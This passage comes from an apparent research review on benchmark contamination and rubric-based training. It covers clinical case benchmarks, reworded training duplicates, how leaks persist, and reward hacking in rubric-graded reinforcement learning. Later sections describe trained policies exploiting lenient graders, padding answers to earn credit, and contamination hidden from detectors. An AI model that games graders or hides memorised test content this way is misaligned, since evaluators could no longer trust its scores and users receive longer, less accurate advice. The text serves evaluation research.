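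Success on unpublished cases is better evidence that a model can diagnose without relying on a published answer. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1, the successor to o1-preview, the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At triage, it named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two experienced physicians.

Even private files can contain the answer. Buckley and colleagues tested CaBot on referral letters for 72 patients with undiagnosed diseases, and it named the specific diagnosis or gene in 63.9% of cases. In a subset of 26 cases where the letter didn't mention the diagnosis, the figure was 30.8%.

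### Habits survive a later date

Testing a model only on cases published after its training data ends keeps the text of those cases out of training, but the same journal still chooses them for their difficulty and teaching value. They tend to involve rare diseases or unusual forms of common ones. Nori and colleagues note that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a benign condition. A model that has read decades of the journal's case conferences can learn to expect a rare disease, which will help it as much on new cases as on old ones.

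The effect can be large. Suppose a common disease is 200 times as frequent as a rare one on a hospital ward, and a patient's findings favour the rare disease by five to one. The odds of the rare disease are then 5 to 200, a probability of about 2%. If the two diseases appear equally often at conferences, the same findings make the rare one 83% likely. A model that applies the conference figure to ordinary patients will greatly overestimate their chance of having the rare disease.

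CaBot gets some of this knowledge directly, because before diagnosing a case it retrieves the expert differentials from two similar conferences, normally published within two years of the case. These serve as examples of style, but they also show which diagnoses experts considered for similar patients. CaBot answered 81% of CPC-Bench's text questions correctly, compared with 76% for o3, the model it runs on. CaBot could also search the medical literature, so the examples may have contributed little to the gain.

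To measure the habit, an evaluator would need cases from a different source, including patients with nothing seriously wrong. A model that relies on the habit would list too many rare diseases for those patients.

### Changing a finding in the case

Recitation should be easier to detect when the memorized answer is wrong. An evaluator could change a finding in a published case to rule out the published diagnosis, then have physicians confirm that the new version makes sense. In one of the Microsoft cases, a hospital patient drank hand sanitizer. He admitted it when asked, and a blood test confirmed it. In an altered version, he would deny it and the test would be negative. If a model still ranked sanitizer poisoning first, its answer would contradict the evidence.

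The model may have overlooked the changed finding rather than remembered the published answer, so the evaluator should make similar changes to cases that the model can't have seen.

| Model's behaviour | Altered published case | Altered unseen case |
|---|---|---|
| Works from the findings | Drops the original diagnosis | Drops it |
| Recites when it can | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Overlooks the change | Keeps it | Keeps it |

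The evaluator should check how far the original diagnosis falls in the list, not only whether it remains, because tests can be wrong and a careful physician might still rank it eighth. The evaluator should also make some harmless changes, such as altering the patient's age by a year, to see how much the list varies anyway.

A model that passes the test may still have recalled the published answer, checked it against the findings and rejected it. That would be reassuring about how it uses its memory, but its score on the original case could still be inflated. The test also doesn't detect learned habits such as favoring rare diseases, since a model can pass by replacing one rare disease with another.

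Removing findings from a case is less informative than changing them. In one CPC-Bench task, Buckley and colleagues removed normal results that a doctor had specifically looked for, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, and top-1 accuracy fell by only about 2 to 3%. A small drop is expected if a model is reciting the answer, but also if it is diagnosing well and the abnormal results are enough to identify the disease.

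When Buckley and colleagues revealed cases in stages, o3's list of diagnoses included the right one 27% of the time after the first stage, and this rose by 28 percentage points by the fifth. Reasoning from the findings would produce that rise, but so could recognising a published case, which becomes easier with each new detail.

### From diagnoses to options

The conference articles also report the tests and consultations that led to the diagnosis, which are closer to decision options. Lopez and colleagues turned these into lists of next steps. Working from the case alone, the typical model named at least three of the listed steps in 20.3% of its attempts. When the researchers added the clinician's diagnoses and next steps to the prompt, the figure rose to 53.8%, even though they had told the models to do their own analysis and not mimic the clinician. Having a list of actions at hand can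 evidently raise a model's coverage a great deal, as having the grader's facts did for Crucible.

Date checks should work for published decision cases much as they do for diagnoses, with the same weaknesses. Altered cases may work better for options than for diagnoses, because a changed fact can rule out one option and leave the rest of the list usable for comparison. The Reddit list for "Should I drop out of high school?" includes looking into early graduation. An evaluator could add that the school doesn't allow it. An agent is probably reciting the list if it still suggests early graduation but drops similar options in unpublished cases when a fact rules them out.

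## Training on reworded copies of test items

A model can train on the content of a test without seeing its exact words, as with the Reddit replies on which Kostiuk and colleagues based their option lists. The closest experiments on how much rewording weakens the leak use programming tasks and logic puzzles.

### Searching a model's training data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. This definition is broader than paraphrase. It also includes a harder problem whose solution contains the answer to the test item.

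Few developers publish their training data, so the team chose Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They searched all the data from the later training stages, which turn the raw model into an assistant, and a random 1% of the text from the first stage, pretraining. The total was about 260 gigabytes.

An embedding model converted every chunk of text and every test item into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a program could find the 0.1% of chunks closest to each test item. The team then took 100 of those chunks from each of five training datasets as candidates. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones Flash flagged.

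They did this for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners, and for a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that checks whether two lists share an element. The task in one training item was to list the shared elements, and anyone who can do that can also tell whether the resulting list is empty.

Every MBPP exercise and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate in the data. Ordinary paraphrases made up 19.3% of the classified MBPP pairs and 9.9% of the classified CodeForces pairs. The largest group, at 42.9% and 63.2% respectively, consisted of different problems that the same algorithm solves. One could reasonably consider many of those useful practice rather than a leak.

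Spiesberger and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates. But false positives could inflate the figures, since one among the 500 candidates is enough to mark an item as duplicated. In a hand-labelled sample, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. That error rate can't explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of the candidates there were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is more sensitive to such errors because true duplicates are much rarer there.

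### Why standard filters miss them

Developers usually clean training data by looking for text it shares with a test. A common rule is to remove anything that shares 13 consecutive words (a "13-gram") with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (any shared 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
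| GPT-3 (any shared 13-gram) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison slightly understates how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and had probably removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch before the search began. Even so, a filter that leaves more than 99% of the remaining MBPP pairs in place gives almost no protection against them.

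Exact copies of test items also end up in training data. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

Some developers now search by meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its models, describes checking the later training data against 30 benchmarks. The check finds candidate matches with two similarity measures and verifies them with a language model, much as in the Olmo search. The report gives paraphrases and translations as examples of what string matching misses.

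### Training on half of a benchmark

A duplicate in the training data doesn't necessarily raise a score. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original items from both halves, and on a related benchmark as a control.

If only the seen half improves, the model has probably memorised items. If both halves improve and the control doesn't, the model has learned something that helps on this benchmark but not much beyond it, which the paper calls shallow generalization. A gain on all three would suggest a broader skill.

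The clearest results came from MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries with two suspects each. A program generates every story from a tree of facts that determines the culprit. The team made duplicates by generating new stories from the same trees, sometimes after changing facts that didn't affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the model to learn from.

| Benchmark and training items | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
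|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, new stories from the same facts | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworded tasks and new code | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |

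On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, and training on reworded copies helped as much as training on exact ones. The model evidently didn't need to have seen a particular mystery to do better on it. It probably learned how MuSR mysteries work in general, since they all depend on things like each suspect's means, motive and opportunity.

Part of the gain came from the worked solutions. In a shorter training run, exact copies of test items raised accuracy to 87.1% when Opus 4.5 wrote the solutions, but only to 82.5% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them. A leaked answer key without reasoning might raise accuracy less.

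The pattern was different on MBPP. Training on exact copies raised scores on the seen half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by only 2.4, which looks like memorisation. Training on reworded copies raised the seen half by 8.7 points and the unseen half by 7.2. It also raised scores on the control, a programming test called HumanEval, by almost 12 points, so the gain from reworded copies wasn't shallow by the paper's definition. Each MBPP percentage has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance could account for a fair part of the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half.

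Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly changed the scores. When the team also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories, training on the resulting puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves of the benchmark. ZebraLogic is a poor test of the method because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of its puzzles.

Spiesberger's team also trained the model on text that was close in meaning to the test items but didn't duplicate them. This produced no substantial gain on any of the benchmarks, and they conclude that a similar topic isn't enough to raise scores substantially. The comparison is weak for MuSR because nothing in the corpus resembled a MuSR mystery. The closest text had a similarity of only about 0.4, where identical texts score 1.

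Spiesberger and colleagues point out problems with their own controls. The control for MuSR is TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, against about 24% for random guessing. TrueDetective is so hard that a model could become noticeably better at solving mysteries and still fail it. The control for ZebraLogic is ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions. The researchers call the flat scores "only weak evidence against transfer". The gain on unseen MuSR items is therefore much better established than the claim that it was shallow.

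### Gains at a realistic rate

In that experiment the model trained on little besides duplicates, whereas in real training they are mixed with a huge amount of other text. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural rate from MBPP, where about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates:

0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000 for each test item

They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR duplicates, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. They trained three base models on this mixture for ten passes. For comparison, they also trained the same base models separately on the ordinary examples alone and on a mixture with exact copies in place of the reworded ones.

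| Accuracy on the unseen half | No duplicates | Reworded copies | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on reworded copies raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points over training on clean data, measured on mysteries the models had never seen. No difference between reworded and exact copies was statistically significant. A developer who removes only the exact copies therefore leaves in material that can raise scores on the rest of the benchmark about as much as the exact copies would.

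The Olmo result is the least convincing of the three. After five passes there was no gap on the unseen half, and part of the later gap appeared because the score of the model with clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

Calling the rate "realistic" is also generous. It comes from beginners' programming exercises, which appear all over the internet, whereas the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Four in 10,000 may be a fair rate for a single item, but all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, so MuSR mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. Few benchmarks will make up that much of anyone's training data.

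### What later training does to a leak

A leak early in training might fade as the model learns from other text. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested this with exact copies of test items. They continued pretraining four small models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion) on 25 billion tokens of text. They inserted five copies of the test items from MBPP and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into the first 2 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained a second version of each model without the copies.

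The contaminated model's scores jumped when it trained on the test items, then fell back as it trained on other text. By the end, the gap between it and its uncontaminated twin was close to zero. Anyone who compared the two models at that point would have concluded that the leak no longer mattered.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained each pair further on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no test items. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the models imitated worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which the models wrote their own answers and received rewards mainly for correct ones. The contaminated model regained its lead under both methods. The lead exceeded 2 percentage points in almost every comparison and reached 4 for the smallest model.

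These differences are small. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the 95% margin of error on a gap between two models is 3 to 4 points, and the researchers didn't repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary. A single 2-point gap would be weak evidence, but similar gaps across two model families and two benchmarks are harder to attribute to chance.

Whether the returning advantage is a false one depends on how far it extends. For each model, Kocyigit and Yildirim compared the contaminated twin's lead on GSM8K with its lead on GSMPlus, a related test whose items they hadn't inserted:

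excess gain = lead on GSM8K − lead on GSMPlus

Suppose the contaminated model scores 3 points higher than its uncontaminated twin on GSM8K and 1 point higher on GSMPlus. The excess gain is the 2 points that don't carry over to GSMPlus.

After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated twins had almost no extra lead on the second test, and the excess gain grew with model size. After reinforcement learning, they led on both tests, and the excess gain shrank with model size and even turned negative. The paper concludes that larger models trained by reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general ability. It attributes this to the test items being good practice material and to the inserted copies using the same prompt as the evaluation.

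The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, many of the leaked items could be semantic duplicates of items in the "uncontaminated" test. HumanEval is a more independent check, and reinforcement learning produced a small lead there too, but the analysis by model size used only the maths tests. The "larger" models also had at most 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

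Another experiment casts some doubt on how much leaked items help models answer reworded versions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition maths problems. Scores rose steeply at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems, scores dropped to almost zero, the same level as models that had never seen the test. The models had at most 344 million parameters and couldn't do competition maths at all without the copies, so they had little ability to generalize from them. The result may not hold for a 7-billion-parameter model that already solves two thirds of MuSR.

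Schaeffer and colleagues agree that fresh text dilutes a leak, but disagree about the effect of later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning their heavily contaminated models on the official training problems made the models worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that they mixed in the copies from the start of pretraining, whereas an earlier study by Kocyigit, which found that fine-tuning helps, added them to existing models. So later training can bring a leak back, but it doesn't always.

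Further training can hide contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examined models that had trained on test items through supervised fine-tuning. After a round of reinforcement learning, every detection method tested did worse on every benchmark, but the paper concludes that further training doesn't make the models forget the items.

### What this means for lists of options

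None of these experiments used lists of options, so their consequences for such lists are a matter of inference.

Removing exact copies of a list probably protects very little. *MiST* (2026), a paper on training language models for cybersecurity, describes a strict version of the standard filter that removes any training example sharing a single 13-gram with a test question or reference answer. An option like "look into early graduation" has only four words, too few to trigger that filter. An evaluator could join all the entries into one text, which would catch a copy of the file but not the forum replies. Matching shorter phrases would remove many unrelated examples, because a phrase like "ask for help" is so common.

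A search by meaning would work better if it looked for the case and the option together. It would find a discussion of leaving school early that mentions equivalency certificates, and ignore the thousands of other pages that mention them. But any thorough article about leaving school would then match half the options on the list. Deleting all such articles would remove knowledge a good adviser needs, so there may be no clear way to distinguish leaked options from ordinary knowledge of the subject.

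The MuSR results also suggest that a partial leak could teach an agent the habits of the team that writes the lists. If 100 of a team's 200 lists leaked, the agent's coverage might also rise on the other 100 cases, and holding out cases by date wouldn't prevent this.

The effect would probably be smaller for lists that people write than on MuSR, because people write less uniformly than the single program that generates every MuSR story. Lists that a language model drafts from a fixed template could come closer to that uniformity. Given the ZebraLogic results, there may be no effect at all.

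The persistence results suggest that a leak that seems to have disappeared after pretraining may come back later, so it seems better to test the finished agent than the base model. Options may also be easier to retain than worked solutions because they are short, and an entire list often fits in 100 tokens. When Schaeffer and colleagues made a heavily contaminated model's output more random, its accuracy fell by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% at 400 tokens.

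An evaluator who can fine-tune a copy of the agent could measure the risk directly with the split-half design, using a second set of lists by independent authors as the control. The agent needs to score well above zero on the control beforehand, or it will be as uninformative as TrueDetective was. Here is an invented result:

| Lists | Coverage before | Coverage after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
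| Same authors, not used | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Independent authors | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Half of the 0.30 gain disappears on lists that the agent hasn't seen, so that part came from memorising items. Another 0.10 disappears when a different team writes the lists, which suggests that it came from learning the first team's habits. The remaining 0.05 may come from better searching or from habits that both teams share. The experiment would estimate how large a gain a leak could produce, but it couldn't show whether a leak had already happened.

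## Training an agent against a fixed list of criteria

A model can learn what is on a list even if the list's text never enters its training data. In reinforcement learning, only the grader reads the list. The model answers a question, the grader scores the answer against the list, and the training program uses the score to make similar answers more or less likely.

Developers use this method for questions that have no single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice. The list is usually a rubric, which is a set of weighted criteria for one question. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met. An evaluator could turn a reference option set into a rubric by rewriting each entry as a criterion, such as "mentions looking into early graduation".

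### How a score changes the model

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Its reward for an answer is usually the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

reward = Σ(wₖ × gₖ) ÷ Σwₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. An answer that meets the first and third earns 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. If all the weights are equal, the reward equals coverage.

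Most experiments with rubrics then use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several answers to the same question:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program works out each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
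4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment, and usually adds a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

Here is an invented group of four answers, graded against a list of 10 equally weighted options:

| Answer | Listed options | Unlisted options | Reward | Advantage |
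|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.3 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | +1.34 |

Answers 1 and 2 each name seven sound options, while answers 3 and 4 each name six. Training still makes answers 1 and 2 less likely because they name fewer of the listed options. A fixed list can therefore train a policy to stop naming unlisted options, at least when answer length is limited.

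### Learning the grader's mistakes

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what a policy learns from this process. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it is supposed to measure.

The team at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated criteria, with about 26 criteria per question in a sample of 500. The model wrote 16 answers per question in each of five passes through the data, so each rubric produced about 80 scores. Those scores may be enough to reveal much of a short list of criteria, depending on how much the answers vary.

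In each field, the researchers used a weak grader in one run and a strong one in another. A reference panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded answers for evaluation but had no influence on training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

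Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-grader runs, most of the apparent new progress consisted of grading errors. Their share was already large at the first check and rose during training. Two larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise on the medical questions.

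The panel is an imperfect standard. In a separate check, its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other. But requiring all three to reject a criterion probably makes the figures too low rather than too high. The researchers ran each configuration only once, which matters less for a 26-point rise than for a small one.

The wrongly credited criteria suggest what would happen with reference options. In about a third of these cases, the answer contained only one of the criterion's two required parts. In Kostiuk and colleagues' cookie example, a lenient grader would accept telling only the colleague when the option was to tell both the colleague and HR, so training would not teach a policy to distinguish the two.

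Graders may give credit for content that isn't there. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the graders kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. The first two figures overstate the problem if the edits left traces of the required content, but they are high enough to be hard to dismiss.

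Wrongly crediting an answer with one option can reverse that answer's effect on training. If the grader mistakenly credits answer 2 in the invented group with a fifth option, the answer's reward rises to 0.5 and its advantage goes from −0.45 to +0.23, so training makes the answer more likely instead of less likely.

### Graders with and without the rubric

A better grader reduces these errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues still found a problem when they compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader to those from the original model. The panel's three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

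The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness, the quality closest to coverage, improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Adding material was therefore the obvious way to earn a higher score. An ordinary reference option set is even more lopsided, because every entry rewards the agent for naming something.

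The preference for the original model depends partly on how the researchers defined quality. They told the judges that did not have the rubric to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Conciseness was also one of the qualities the judges rated. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they put a policy that has learned to write long answers at a disadvantage. No physicians compared the answers. The result is good evidence that the rubric score and overall quality can move in opposite directions, but weaker evidence of how much worse the trained model was.

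*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but explains it differently. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model's score on the criteria specific to each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria about whether the answer suits the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the applicable criteria in the separate set.

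The researchers blame adding up the criteria, which lets a policy make up for missing the crucial advice by mentioning several easy things. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

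They then sorted the same criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall score recovered nearly 40%, while making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing. So adding up the criteria is part of the cause, but most of the loss remains after changing that, and the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could account for some of the rest. (Another possible remedy is to change which criteria count during training, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026).)

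The reversal did not occur for writing tasks in the same study. Policies trained on them improved on both kinds of score, and judges without a rubric preferred them almost every time. On science questions, the judges disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in 1.2% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. A judge without a list has its own preferences, so evaluators who check an option list this way should use several judges, and ideally some people as well.

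Lists of options seem closer to the medical rubrics than to the writing tasks. In the medical experiment, the easiest way to earn reward was to name an item without analysing it, and a grader that checks only coverage likewise gives credit for just naming an option. Grouping the entries would be an awkward fix, since a list of alternatives has no natural sets that an adviser must name together. It would probably be more practical to ask for a reason with each option and deduct points for bad options.

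### Measuring what the policy has absorbed

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure of how much a policy has learned about rubrics, called the self-internalization gap. It doesn't need a grader. They put the rubric into the model's prompt and had it write 10 answers to each of 300 evaluation questions. They then calculated how probable the model found those same answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

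Δ = average of (ℓ without rubric − ℓ with rubric)

Here ℓ is the average log probability that the model assigns to each token of an answer. Suppose ℓ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it (e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74). A gap of zero would mean that the rubric makes no difference to how probable the answers are.

The gap moved closely with the panel's rubric scores during training, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training, around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel.

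The researchers measured the gap on questions they had kept out of training. This matters for leakage because the policy was never rewarded on those questions' rubrics and so could not have memorised them through its scores. If the gap closes anyway, the policy must have learned something that applies to many rubrics. It now writes more as if it could see a rubric, even for a question whose rubric is new.

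The share of medical criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4% for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, but only from 21.1% to 33.7% for specific factual statements. This suggests that the policy learned to add disclaimers, which suit almost any medical question, more readily than facts that depend on the case. A policy trained on option lists might likewise learn to suggest waiting or asking an expert long before it learned to find the less obvious options.

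A closing gap doesn't show that the policy has become a better adviser. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet the judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The same automated process produced both the training and evaluation rubrics, so the policy may have learned patterns specific to that process. If some evaluation questions were reworded training questions, a memorised rubric would help with those too.

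The gap could also be used to look for memory of particular lists, by measuring it on the training questions as well. Here is an invented result:

| Questions | Gap before training | Gap after training | Amount closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Kept out of training | −0.30 | −0.18 | 0.12 |

Of the policy's gain, 0.12 would carry over to new questions. The other 0.08 appears only on questions it trained on, so it may come from remembering their lists or from having practised those questions. An evaluator needs access to the model's token probabilities to measure this, so the method can't be used on many commercial systems.

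Training still raised the score much less than putting the rubric in the prompt did. According to the panel, the original medical model met 25% of the criteria by weight without the rubric and 75% with it. Training with the weak grader raised the score without the rubric to 38% at best.

### Showing the list on purpose

That large difference has led some researchers to use the rubric as teaching material. In self-distillation, one copy of the model acts as the teacher and another as the student. The student is given only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is given the question and the rubric, and at each point in the student's answer it assigns probabilities to the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student gets guidance on every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

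In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied this to planning research. They converted 20,000 scientific papers into questions with ten criteria each, then trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the computer science portion. Some models learned from a teacher that had the rubric, some from rubric rewards with GRPO, and some from the teacher and then the rewards. The scores are averages over five tests, all of which use rubrics.

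| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.24 | 29.72 | 33.74 |
| Rewards only | 22.54 | 31.75 | 35.86 |
| Teacher only | 25.26 | 32.14 | 35.84 |
| Teacher, then rewards | 27.81 | 34.76 | 38.55 |

The combination did best at every model size. It also used more training than either method alone, but it still scored highest on one of the tests when the researchers trained the smallest model for 400 steps under every schedule. With the teacher alone, that model's score peaked at around 200 steps and then declined, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the information that only the teacher has.

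Rubric scores can improve while answers get worse, so comparisons made without those rubrics are more informative. Three judge models compared research plans from versions of the smallest model on general qualities such as originality and soundness. The version that learned only from the teacher beat the original in 73.6% of comparisons.

The version further trained with rewards beat the original in only 68.2% of comparisons. Its advantage in originality grew, but its advantage in soundness and practicality shrank. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to reward hacking, in which the model wrote longer answers to match more criteria. On this evidence, showing the list to a teacher did less harm than rewarding the model for matching it.

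*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for medical and science questions. Learning from a teacher, with no calls to a grader during training, raised medical scores by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO. In one medical comparison, the share of false claims rose from 30.5% to 45.1% under GRPO but only to 35.1% with the teacher. A language model checked the claims, and the researchers treat this result only as supporting evidence.

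Not every attempt has worked. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, models that learned from a teacher that had the rubric scored lower on average than the original models. The smaller model scored 36.6, compared with 39.2 for its original version. This method had a smaller budget for generating answers than the other methods, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

### How much of a list the question gives away

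Wang and colleagues wrote each question from a paper's goal and background, and based the reference answer on the paper's methods and experiments, so that the criteria wouldn't simply repeat the question. To measure how predictable the criteria were, they also had a language model read each question with its criteria and mark the ones it could infer directly from the question.

| Dataset | Criteria inferable from the question |
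|---|---|
| PaperGym | 3.7% |
| HealthBench | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.4% |
| ResearchQA | 19.2% |
| ResearchPlanGen-ML | 31.3% |
| ResearchPlanGen-ArXiv | 34.1% |

A policy could meet up to a third of the criteria in some of these sets by rephrasing the question. The rates are uncertain because the model saw the criteria before deciding whether it could have inferred them, and it had also generated PaperGym's criteria. A more direct test would have systems predict the list and assessors count the matches, as is planned for RAGTIME. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes training a model to make this kind of prediction, so the share of criteria that models can infer may grow as they improve.

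A competent adviser should be able to work out the options from the facts of the case, so a low rate of correct guesses isn't always good. If nobody could work them out, the list would reflect the peculiar choices of whoever wrote it. The options should be hard to guess from the title but possible to work out from the full description, so an evaluator would need to measure the rate for each.

Option lists may also be riskier to show to a teacher than rubrics. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) distinguishes "hard" information, such as the answer to a sum, from "soft" information, such as a rubric that many different answers could satisfy. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that the more the information presupposes the solution, the more likely the student is to memorise it. PaperGym's results fit this, since a teacher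 with the rubric produced better students than a teacher with the reference answer.

A list of options for one case is close to the answer, so it probably belongs nearer the hard end. A developer could instead show the teacher the decision-maker's objectives. Siebert and Keeney found that objectives help people think of more and better alternatives. The student would then have to learn to generate options from objectives, and the developer could keep the list for the evaluator.

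## Changing the list during training

A developer can change the criteria during training, either by scoring a different part of the list at each step or by writing new criteria in response to the policy's latest answers. Both methods aim to stop the policy from exploiting weak criteria. Neither keeps the list secret, but writing new criteria can reward the policy for sound options missing from the original list.

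### Scoring a random part of the list
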